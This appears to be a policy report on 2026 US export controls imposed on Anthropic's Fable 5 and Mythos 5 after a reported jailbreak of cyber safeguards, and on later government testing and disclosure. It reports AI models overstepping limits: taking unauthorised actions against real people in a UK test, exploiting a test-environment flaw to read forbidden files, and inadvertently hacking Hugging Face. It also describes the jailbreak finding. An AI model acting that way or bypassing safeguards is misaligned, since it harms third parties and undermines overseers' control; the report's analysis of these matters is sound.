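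The deadline passed with the models still online. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatening criminal and civil penalties if it did. Lutnick did not say why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

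The restrictions allowed American users to keep their access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and some of its own employees were foreign nationals. It disabled both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. and left its older models running.

### A narrow flaw, or a refusal to fix a serious one

David Sacks, a White House adviser and formerly its lead official on AI, gave the administration's account on X the next day. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a jailbreak in the guardrails separating the public model from the unrestricted one. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. According to Sacks, the administration then issued the control "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the flaw (Tom's Hardware). Sacks wrote that the flaw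 enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic described the flaw as narrow and said it had received only verbal evidence from the government. It said it had also seen a demonstration in which the technique uncovered a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass. The statement mentioned no earlier request to fix anything.

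Anthropic published the results of its own tests on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

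These findings come from an interested party, but they have some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and wrote "It's not a jailbreak" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that network defenders need to ask. However, Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, so she was not a randomly chosen referee. CAISI also tested the safeguards before and after Anthropic strengthened them. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong".

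The two sides may have been arguing about different dangers. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguished two grounds for controlling a model. A government can act because the model lets an adversary do something that other available tools do not, or because it has a sensitive capability, even if rival models have it too. Anthropic argued on the first ground. Officials seem to have been closer to the second, although they were thinking of Mythos as a whole. One told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

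From that position, it hardly matters that Haiku could match what Amazon's researchers obtained, because someone who gets past the safeguards in one place may get past them in another, and the model they protect is far more capable than Haiku. That worry is reasonable, but officials already had grounds for it on 9 June, because Anthropic had said at launch that it expected people to find some jailbreaks. A narrow one two days later added little to what the government already knew about the safeguards.

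The evidence partly supports Sacks's claim of a refusal. Anthropic argued its case and kept the models online until it received a legal order. It is less clear whether Amodei also refused to repair the flaw. The eventual repair took up to two and a half weeks, so withdrawing the model was the only immediate remedy Anthropic could have offered on 12 June.

### The legal instrument

Lutnick used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind US controls on civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. The Commerce Department applies it through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software and technical information as well as physical goods. Normally the department publishes a rule listing which items need a licence for which destinations. It can act more quickly by sending an is-informed letter, which privately notifies one company that a particular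 export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) noted that the department had already sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, usually about specific customers. The article called the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

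The order applied to people inside the United States through the deemed export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil as an export to that person's home country. The rule exempts US citizens and permanent residents, but it covers a French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco, so letting her handle controlled technology can require the same licence as sending it to France.

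Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* set out the main objections to Lutnick's letter, which Bloomberg had published on 16 June. One objection concerns the provisions he cited. The first covers military-intelligence uses by users from specified countries, including China and Russia, but the letter restricted all non-Americans, including those from allied countries, and did not explain what military-intelligence use the models enabled. The second provision allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

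A more basic objection is that using a model over the internet may not be an export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology. A user who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but never sees the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. In 2016 the Commerce Department said that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

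The department could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers (distillation). Harvard Law Review answered that the deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to the human-readable source code. By the same logic, the risk of distillation should not turn ordinary use of a chatbot into a release.

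Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government and called its authority "plausible". He argued that a model's weights are clearly technology and that some of its answers might be too, if they contain information necessary to build tools for cyberattacks. But he doubted that remote use of a model is an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* added that Lutnick's letter targeted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

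The restrictions also drew complaints about procedure. In a letter of 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute sets out for emerging technology (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether other models had the same capability, and whether officials had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem first. A few days later, the start-up Legion LegalTech sued the government on statutory and constitutional grounds, according to Lawfare.

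The objection about remote access looks the strongest, at least for ordinary customers. A developer could not use it against a narrower order covering foreign employees who work directly with a model's weights. Even such an order could do great damage, because American laboratories depend on foreign researchers, including some of those needed to repair the flaw.

A good legal argument also gives a company little immediate help when a letter arrives. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it within hours, and the department had lifted the controls by the end of the month. Officials can send an is-informed letter regardless of how they learned of the danger, whether through a phone call from a rival or a voluntary test. This makes the chilling-effect argument plausible, even if nobody used a letter to act on a voluntary test in June.

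### How the models came back

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday and that officials were demanding guardrails nobody could bypass. Many security experts think such guardrails are impossible for any current model. Two days later, Politico described an emerging deal that would restore access and create a joint method for judging how dangerous future jailbreaks were.

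The technical part of the solution was a new classifier that Anthropic trained while working with the government. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during everyday programming.

Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, returned first. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply it to organisations named in an annex, those organisations' foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign employees. Reddie (2026) quoted his finding that there were now appropriate safeguards for "certain trusted partners". Fable 5 remained restricted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

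A further letter on 30 June withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after Lutnick imposed it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) described the result as "a fragile truce" between the two sides.

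Lutnick set conditions and Anthropic accepted them. They read like the price of getting back online, in the view of The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. His letter of 26 June had already recorded a promise by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. On 30 June Anthropic published four commitments, which it described as a mixture of existing work and new proposals:

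- It will give designated government partners expanded early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. They will also get the safeguards, and can test both before broad release with help from Anthropic's technical staff.
- When it identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will investigate quickly and notify the government. It will also share the new safeguards it builds in response.
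- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and provide a significant amount of computing power.
- It will work towards a voluntary security and testing standard for all frontier developers.

The first of these is more pre-deployment sharing. In the second, Anthropic has agreed to tell officials about the kind of problem that led to the June order, which could matter more to a company worried about enforcement. Anthropic's post mentioned no limit on what officials may do with such reports. If the Commerce Department restricted a later model because of one, that would be a clear case of enforcement triggered by disclosure.

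Anthropic is trying to reduce that risk by getting agreement on which jailbreaks are serious. It began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale scores a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy the technique is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same things. But the scale would bind officials only if they adopted it.

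### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced three models, of which GPT-5.6 Sol was the most capable. It released them only to a small group of partners, about 20 organisations according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said the company had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch, and had limited the release "at their request".

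OpenAI presented the limit as voluntary and temporary. It wrote that this sort of government access process should not become the "long-term default", and that it had agreed because this was the best route to a broad release within weeks. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) described a process in which OpenAI submitted customers' names and officials gave feedback. But Sam Altman had told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", as quoted in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

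There is no good evidence that a test result prompted the request. Stan traced it to conversations with the White House Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy, and to a general concern about what such a capable model could do in the wrong hands. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), the administration wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before hostile users had access. In OpenAI's own tests, Sol found flaws in two web browsers and some of the components of an attack, but did not put together a complete working attack on its own, so OpenAI placed it below the "Critical" level for cyber risk in its internal safety framework.

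Even so, officials were able to ask for a staged launch because OpenAI had told them that a launch was coming and what the models could do. This makes the case closer to disclosure-triggered enforcement than Anthropic's was, although as far as anyone has said, OpenAI disclosed a plan and a general level of ability, not a newly discovered danger.

OpenAI would probably have gained little by launching Sol without showing it to officials first. Two weeks earlier, an administration official had told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration. OpenAI's announcement said that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of hacking ability, so the launch alone would have attracted attention. If officials had objected after the launch, OpenAI might have had to recall a model already on sale. In the terms used earlier for the developer's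 choice, L was a few weeks of limited sales, M could have been a shutdown like Anthropic's, and r was high. Under those conditions, a developer does better by showing officials its model first.

### Whose information set off the controls

The same reasoning applies to Anthropic. If it had never let the US government test Fable 5, Amazon's researchers could still have tested the model after its launch, Jassy would still have had something to tell Bessent, and officials could still have sent the letter. On the reported facts, the order would have come at about the same time. The Amazon report therefore doesn't support step 4 of the chilling-effect argument, that sharing raises the chance of a restriction.

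Prior sharing did not prevent the restriction. Anthropic had given the government testing time and advance notice, and had received no objection, but its own side says it got only 90 minutes' warning. Developers who had hoped that a government test would protect them from later enforcement learned that it might not. In the earlier calculation, this lowers b, the benefit of sharing, without increasing its disadvantages. A company could respond by sharing less because testing was less useful to it than it had thought, and the remedy would be better assurances from the government.

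Another explanation of the order does involve Anthropic's own disclosures. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials were worried about access to Mythos from China. The order fits this concern better than it fits the jailbreak. Approved partners already had Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards, so a way around Fable's safeguards was no reason to take Mythos 5 from them. Lutnick cited a provision about foreign military intelligence. In his letter of 26 June, he discussed "diversion risks" (the chance that a product ends up with the wrong people) and restored access to Mythos 5 through a list of approved recipients.

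If concern about China was important, Anthropic had provided some of the relevant information itself by telling officials about the 50 additional organisations. But Semafor could not establish how the White House had learned of the Chinese access. Hoefer noted that the account relied on a single source and that Anthropic said nobody had raised the issue with the company. The timing also suggests that Amazon's report was decisive. The National Security Agency had already been pressing for controls, but the administration did not impose them until the day after Jassy's call. Most likely, worries about recipients had made officials ready to act, and the jailbreak report prompted them to do so.

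A developer that feared a repeat of the trouble over partners might tell officials less about its customers or choose them more carefully, but it would have no particular reason to withhold its models from CAISI.

Anthropic's public warnings in April that Mythos was too dangerous for general release may also have given officials a reason to treat any weakness in Fable's safeguards as an emergency. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggested this in comments that Ma quoted, though he acknowledged that the government might have reached the same conclusion itself. It probably would have for models this capable, because officials were working with Anthropic on Glasswing and could see what Mythos did.

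### Whether the Pentagon dispute made Anthropic a target

Anthropic was already in a dispute with another part of the administration. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted to exclude domestic mass surveillance and the control of autonomous weapons. When talks failed early in 2026, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a label no American business had received before. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

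Several facts suggest that this history affected what happened in June. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Months earlier, Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation. An Axios report that Willison (2026) recommended attributed the shutdown to personality clashes.

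Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute was the reason. Reece (2026) replied on his blog that the mistrust surely influences such decisions anyway. Other facts are stronger evidence against the theory than Sacks's denial. Amazon, which raised the alarm, had billions of dollars at stake in Anthropic and no evident part in the Pentagon's quarrel. The administration had approved most of the foreign partners for Mythos after that quarrel began, and had not objected to Fable's launch. A government looking for a pretext could have used UK AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak, which was potentially more serious than Amazon's finding. The controls also ended after 18 days, once Anthropic made a specific repair and promised closer cooperation.

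OpenAI's case partly supports the same conclusion. Altman sat beside President Trump at the G7 summit on 17 June, yet within ten days OpenAI also had to hold back its best model. Officials' concern about cyber capabilities evidently extended beyond a company they disliked. However, the government negotiated its request with OpenAI and gave Anthropic an ultimatum. This difference is partly due to timing, since officials had more time to discuss an unreleased model than one already in public use, as Fable 5 was. Bad relations plausibly contributed too, especially to how quickly officials concluded that Anthropic was not taking them seriously. The dispute is therefore a more convincing explanation for how harshly the government acted than for why it acted at all.

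If officials did single Anthropic out, other developers have less reason to think that sharing models is dangerous. They would conclude that the government restricts companies it distrusts, and that they could easily lose its trust by suddenly refusing to share. This gives them a motive to keep cooperating, but not necessarily to be candid. A company can submit every model on time, avoid public warnings like those Anthropic gave in April, and still volunteer as little as possible about its staff's concerns.

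## What developers shared before and after June 2026

The only documented cut in evaluators' access to models in the six months after the controls of 12 June was at UK AISI, and the White House had requested it. If the controls made developers afraid of government testing, developers should have shown officials less afterwards and pulled back more from CAISI than from UK AISI, since the British government has much less power over them. Much less is publicly known about CAISI's access than about UK AISI's.

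### Access to major releases

Before June 2026, at least one developer worked closely with government researchers. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) summarises an account Anthropic gave in September 2025. Anthropic said it had given the researchers internal security information and access to its models at several stages of development, in versions that customers never saw. The researchers tried to get round early safeguards, and Anthropic said it changed its defences in response to what they found.

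UK AISI later had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The institute had estimated in February 2026 that the cyber capabilities of frontier models were doubling every 4.7 months. The Decoder reported that the institute found Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had both "substantially exceeded" that trend.

Government evaluators continued to get deep access for at least six weeks after the June controls. UK AISI tested Mythos 5 and six other models between 25 and 28 July, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. During the tests, models took unauthorised actions against real people. Cyber safeguards were off, so this would have been an obvious test for Anthropic to refuse if the controls had made it determined to show governments less.

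Anthropic also kept publishing unflattering findings. On 1 September it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which again share one underlying model. In their *System Card* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that a model's own misbehaviour could cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents. It also disclosed that an outside tester had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to access. These disclosures may not be entirely voluntary, because Anthropic engages outside evaluators under a framework that it uses to comply with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice.

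OpenAI announced on 1 September that its Astra model would soon be widely available. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI said Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber risk and that only trusted testers would get the model's strongest cyber abilities at first. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card, which includes a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

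In the table, "unknown" means that the sources named in this report leave the point open.

| Release | Model and developer | CAISI access before release | UK AISI access before release | What was published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI | Tested that month; unknown whether before release | Unknown | OpenAI's account of the joint work |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic (limited release) | Unknown | Yes; length unknown | System card; UK AISI results |
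| Before June 2026 | GPT-5.5, OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown | UK AISI results |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic | US government testers had access; length unknown | Yes; a "brief" first round | System card; UK AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak |
| 16 June 2026 | GLM-5.2, Z.ai | Assessed after release | Unknown | CAISI assessment |
| 26 June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI (limited release) | Officials saw plans and capabilities; CAISI testing unknown | Unknown; tested in July | OpenAI announcement; UK AISI results |
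| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic | Unknown | No, for Mythos 5.1 | System card with METR findings |
| Announced 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI's "critical" cyber rating |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic | Unknown | Reportedly no | Unknown |
| 22 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI | Unknown | Reportedly no | Unknown |
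| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown | System card with METR report |
| After May 2026 agreements | Models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

After the controls, the table shows no confirmed pre-release CAISI test of a new American model. This is weak evidence that developers refused to share models, because CAISI had stopped publishing its reports, and public evidence of testing would have shrunk even if developers had shared as much as before. Congress began asking in August why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

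Some evidence suggests that American officials were still seeing unreleased models in late 2026. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines such models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. He also wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, showing a model to officials can lead to restrictions, as the chilling-effect argument assumes, but developers have kept doing it. He did not name the models or explain how officials had stopped them.

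### Why UK AISI missed new models in September

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI first. In *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Kelly (2026) described this as the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's models. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) cited press reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get access to these models either.

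Two days later, Politico reported that the White House Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that the administration made the request to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, and both companies declined to comment.

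On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that developers could again give Britain early access to models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

The request best explains what happened to the 22 September models, since it applied to both companies and officials from both governments acknowledged it. Fear of what UK AISI might find explains much less, because the institute cannot restrict an American model and both companies had let it test their models before.

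Mythos 5.1 is harder to interpret because Anthropic had its own safety reason to hold back. In August the company said that failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour had contributed to the July incident at UK AISI. It paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment. When Mythos 5.1 launched, Anthropic had not finished reviewing the institute's transcripts. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 still took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5.

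Anthropic's launch announcement is more consistent with a government request. The company said that only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 and that it was coordinating with the government to add international partners. Politico also treated the missing test as a sign that Anthropic had complied. However, limiting the release to US organisations would not by itself have excluded UK AISI. Ticong pointed out that the institute had tested Mythos 5 despite a similar limit. The request was probably the main cause, but nobody has published its date, and the July incident may have contributed.

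Anthropic might also have wanted to avoid an evaluator that had just published embarrassing results about its model. That would be a chilling effect caused by publicity, not enforcement. This is less likely because the system card for Mythos 5.1 includes unflattering findings, including one from an outside tester.

Fear of enforcement may still have made the companies more willing to comply. After the June controls, Anthropic could easily have treated a White House request about a foreign testing body as an order. In that case, it would have feared punishment for sharing against the government's wishes. The chilling-effect argument concerns a different fear, that a developer will be punished for what sharing reveals. No report suggests that either company had this worry about UK AISI.

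The official's claim that the policy applied to every frontier model is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's testing of Fable 5 before its launch in June. American testers may have gone first then too, but left enough time for UK AISI. If the US review takes up all the time before a launch, a rule that American testers go first prevents anyone else from testing the model before its release.

If the request was the cause, UK AISI should have regained access after October. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were an early opportunity, but it is unknown whether the institute saw them before release.

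### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

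OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently disclosed serious incidents. In July, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI acknowledged in a report on 26 August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent this, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic published its account of the UK AISI incident the same month.

No public evidence shows that these disclosures caused the FTC's investigation. It began during the summer, so some of the companies' admissions may have come after it started. The FTC's questions about safety incidents suggest a connection, but the agency would probably have heard about the worst incidents without the companies' help, since Hugging Face was a victim of one and a British government body had recorded another.

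The demands also give developers little reason to avoid CAISI, because a subpoena can cover a company's internal documents whether or not the company has shared a model with the government. A worried developer would gain more from writing less down or publishing shorter accounts of what went wrong. The FTC relied on its power over unfair and deceptive practices. That could also discourage developers from making detailed public promises about safeguards, because investigators can compare those promises with later events.

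Some of this disclosure may soon become mandatory. On 9 October the president's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. As with the FTC's demands, the incidents themselves could have prompted this statement even if the companies had not described them openly.

### The cryptography disclosures

In a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said that while testing unreleased models in recent months, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government.

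The government had already made the discoveries public on 2 December, when the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that "American SI companies have disclosed discoveries" affecting some cryptography in current use. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI.) The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) compared this notice with one the NSA issued alone that day. In the joint notice, the three bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, while in its own notice the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

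On 3 December the New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA had privately asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) dated the request to several weeks earlier. VandeHei gave a similar account and added that Google had also reported progress, though to a lesser extent. He wrote that the companies had told both the NSA and CAISI about the work, which intelligence officials feared China could steal. He could not establish whether all the companies had paused their research.

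The NSA has disputed these reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The companies' statement of 5 December did not announce a pause or mention a request for one. It cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and begun adding safeguards against new attacks on widely used cryptography.

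The companies' disclosure led to the public warning, as both sides have said. The evidence that it also led to a request for a pause comes from anonymous sources, and the NSA rejects their account. If those sources are right, this is closer to enforcement triggered by disclosure than anything that happened in June, because the companies had found the weaknesses with unreleased models and the NSA might have had nothing to act on if they had kept quiet. But officials would still only have made a request, with no reported penalty for refusing.

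In the earlier calculation, enforcement discourages disclosure most when officials are unlikely to learn of a problem another way. That was true of the cryptographic weaknesses, yet Anthropic and OpenAI reported them only months after the June controls. Both companies had strong reasons to report them. Attackers could use the weaknesses against the companies' own systems, which Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move to new encryption standards by the first half of 2027. A pause in cryptography research would also probably harm them much less than a restriction on a product. Their decision shows that they will still report some serious dangers, but it is weak evidence of whether they would report one that threatened a launch.

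It also does not rule out that fear of enforcement affected when companies reported. A nervous company might wait a few weeks before reporting, and outsiders cannot check for this because the companies are not publishing exact discovery dates.

The companies now disclose less to the public. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and another on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. In December, the companies withheld their methods and the names of the affected algorithms. The greater danger of the December findings is enough to explain this, since publishing the details could help attackers before anyone had replaced the vulnerable encryption.

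### Private evaluators inside the laboratories

That autumn, two developers gave private evaluators much deeper access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

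In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays to publication.

Economic theory suggests that a developer afraid of enforcement might choose evaluators with no power over its products. These arrangements fit that prediction, but they would also make sense without that fear. Private evaluators can study a company's internal use of its models over many months, which is hard for a small government office to do. Anthropic was already using METR to test its models before it announced the closer arrangement.

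The publication terms are difficult to reconcile with a general retreat from scrutiny. Officials can read METR's reports and could restrict a model because of them. A company that mainly wanted to keep bad news from the government would not invite evaluators whose reports it cannot veto. The developers may still prefer private evaluators because they find them more competent or predictable than officials. We would need to know whether CAISI received less access as METR received more to show that private access had replaced government access, and neither company has published that information.

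### CAISI's new reporting line

Developers also have reason to reconsider who they are dealing with when they share a model with CAISI. On 12 October The Information reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

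These two offices spoke with OpenAI before the staged release of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Cairncross's office also made the September request about UK AISI. Model testers therefore now answer, at least informally, to people who have asked developers to limit model access. A developer might reasonably conclude that a worrying test result will reach decision-makers sooner and is more likely to lead to a restriction.

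The change could also make testing more useful to developers, because a company may be able to rely more on a good result if the testers and the decision-makers work together. Prior testing did not protect Anthropic in June. Supporters of the move told the Associated Press that it could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

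Critics worry about political influence over the findings. The centre is poorly placed to reassure them because it had one director for only days in April, lost the next after a few months and still has no permanent head.

The June controls only partly explain the closer relationship. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months before the October report, or around April. Developers who understood this arrangement may already have changed what they shared by June, so a comparison that starts in June could miss part of the effect.

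### Other influences on the record

The June controls ended with Anthropic promising the government more early access. That promise would encourage sharing even if the controls discouraged it. If Anthropic shared more with the US government afterwards, this could be because the controls did not discourage it or because it feared breaking its promise.

Pressure on the other developers creates a similar problem. In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which organisations could use the newest frontier models. A White House official replied that the administration does not provide approvals for private companies' AI releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Companies under this pressure may keep sharing models because refusing looks dangerous. Participation could then stay high even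 if fear of enforcement strongly discouraged them from sharing anything they are free to withhold. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to go public, which gave them another reason to avoid an open dispute with the government.

Developers were becoming less open well before June 2026. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored companies on 100 kinds of information they might publish. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The two averages are not directly comparable because the index changed many of its questions and assessed a different set of companies, but most companies scored in both years did worse. OpenAI lost 14 points and Anthropic lost 5. Only some of the companies let outside evaluators test their models before release. A further decline after June 2026 could therefore be a continuation of an older trend.

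There are also very few companies to compare, and nearly all the detailed evidence concerns Anthropic and OpenAI. A single decision by either, such as Anthropic's pause in external cyber tests, can look like an industry-wide trend.

The terms of sharing are also secret. The Office of the National Cyber Director declined to release key documents about the August testing framework, despite an agreement it had reached with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without those terms, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer that shares a model late is avoiding scrutiny or following the rules. Officials had reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions close to release, which would lead to late sharing even if enforcement did not discourage developers.

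The table also would not show whether a developer had shortened CAISI's access. A developer that gave CAISI a model for four weeks in May and a similar one for four days in October could truthfully say that the government tested both models before release.

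## What developers, officials and experts say

After the June restrictions, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI announced that it would share less with the US government. This is weak evidence of their plans, because a company planning to share less would have good reason not to say so. The people who openly predicted that developers would share less were mostly lawyers, security specialists and policy writers. Nearly everyone who has taken a position has some stake in the answer.

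### Whether cooperation still pays

An anonymous expert in cyber law made the chilling-effect argument four days after the restrictions, in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). If Anthropic thought the government's tests were inaccurate and officials still took such aggressive action, the expert asked, "why would a future frontier model want to do anything to collaborate"? The expert's employer and clients are unknown, so readers cannot tell what the expert stood to gain. The question's premise is also doubtful, because the test that reportedly led to the controls was Amazon's, not the government's.

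In the same article, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit focused on technological innovation, predicted instead that companies would "perform for decision makers" and spend their resources on keeping regulators happy. A company doing this would have more contact with officials but might tell them less about its problems.

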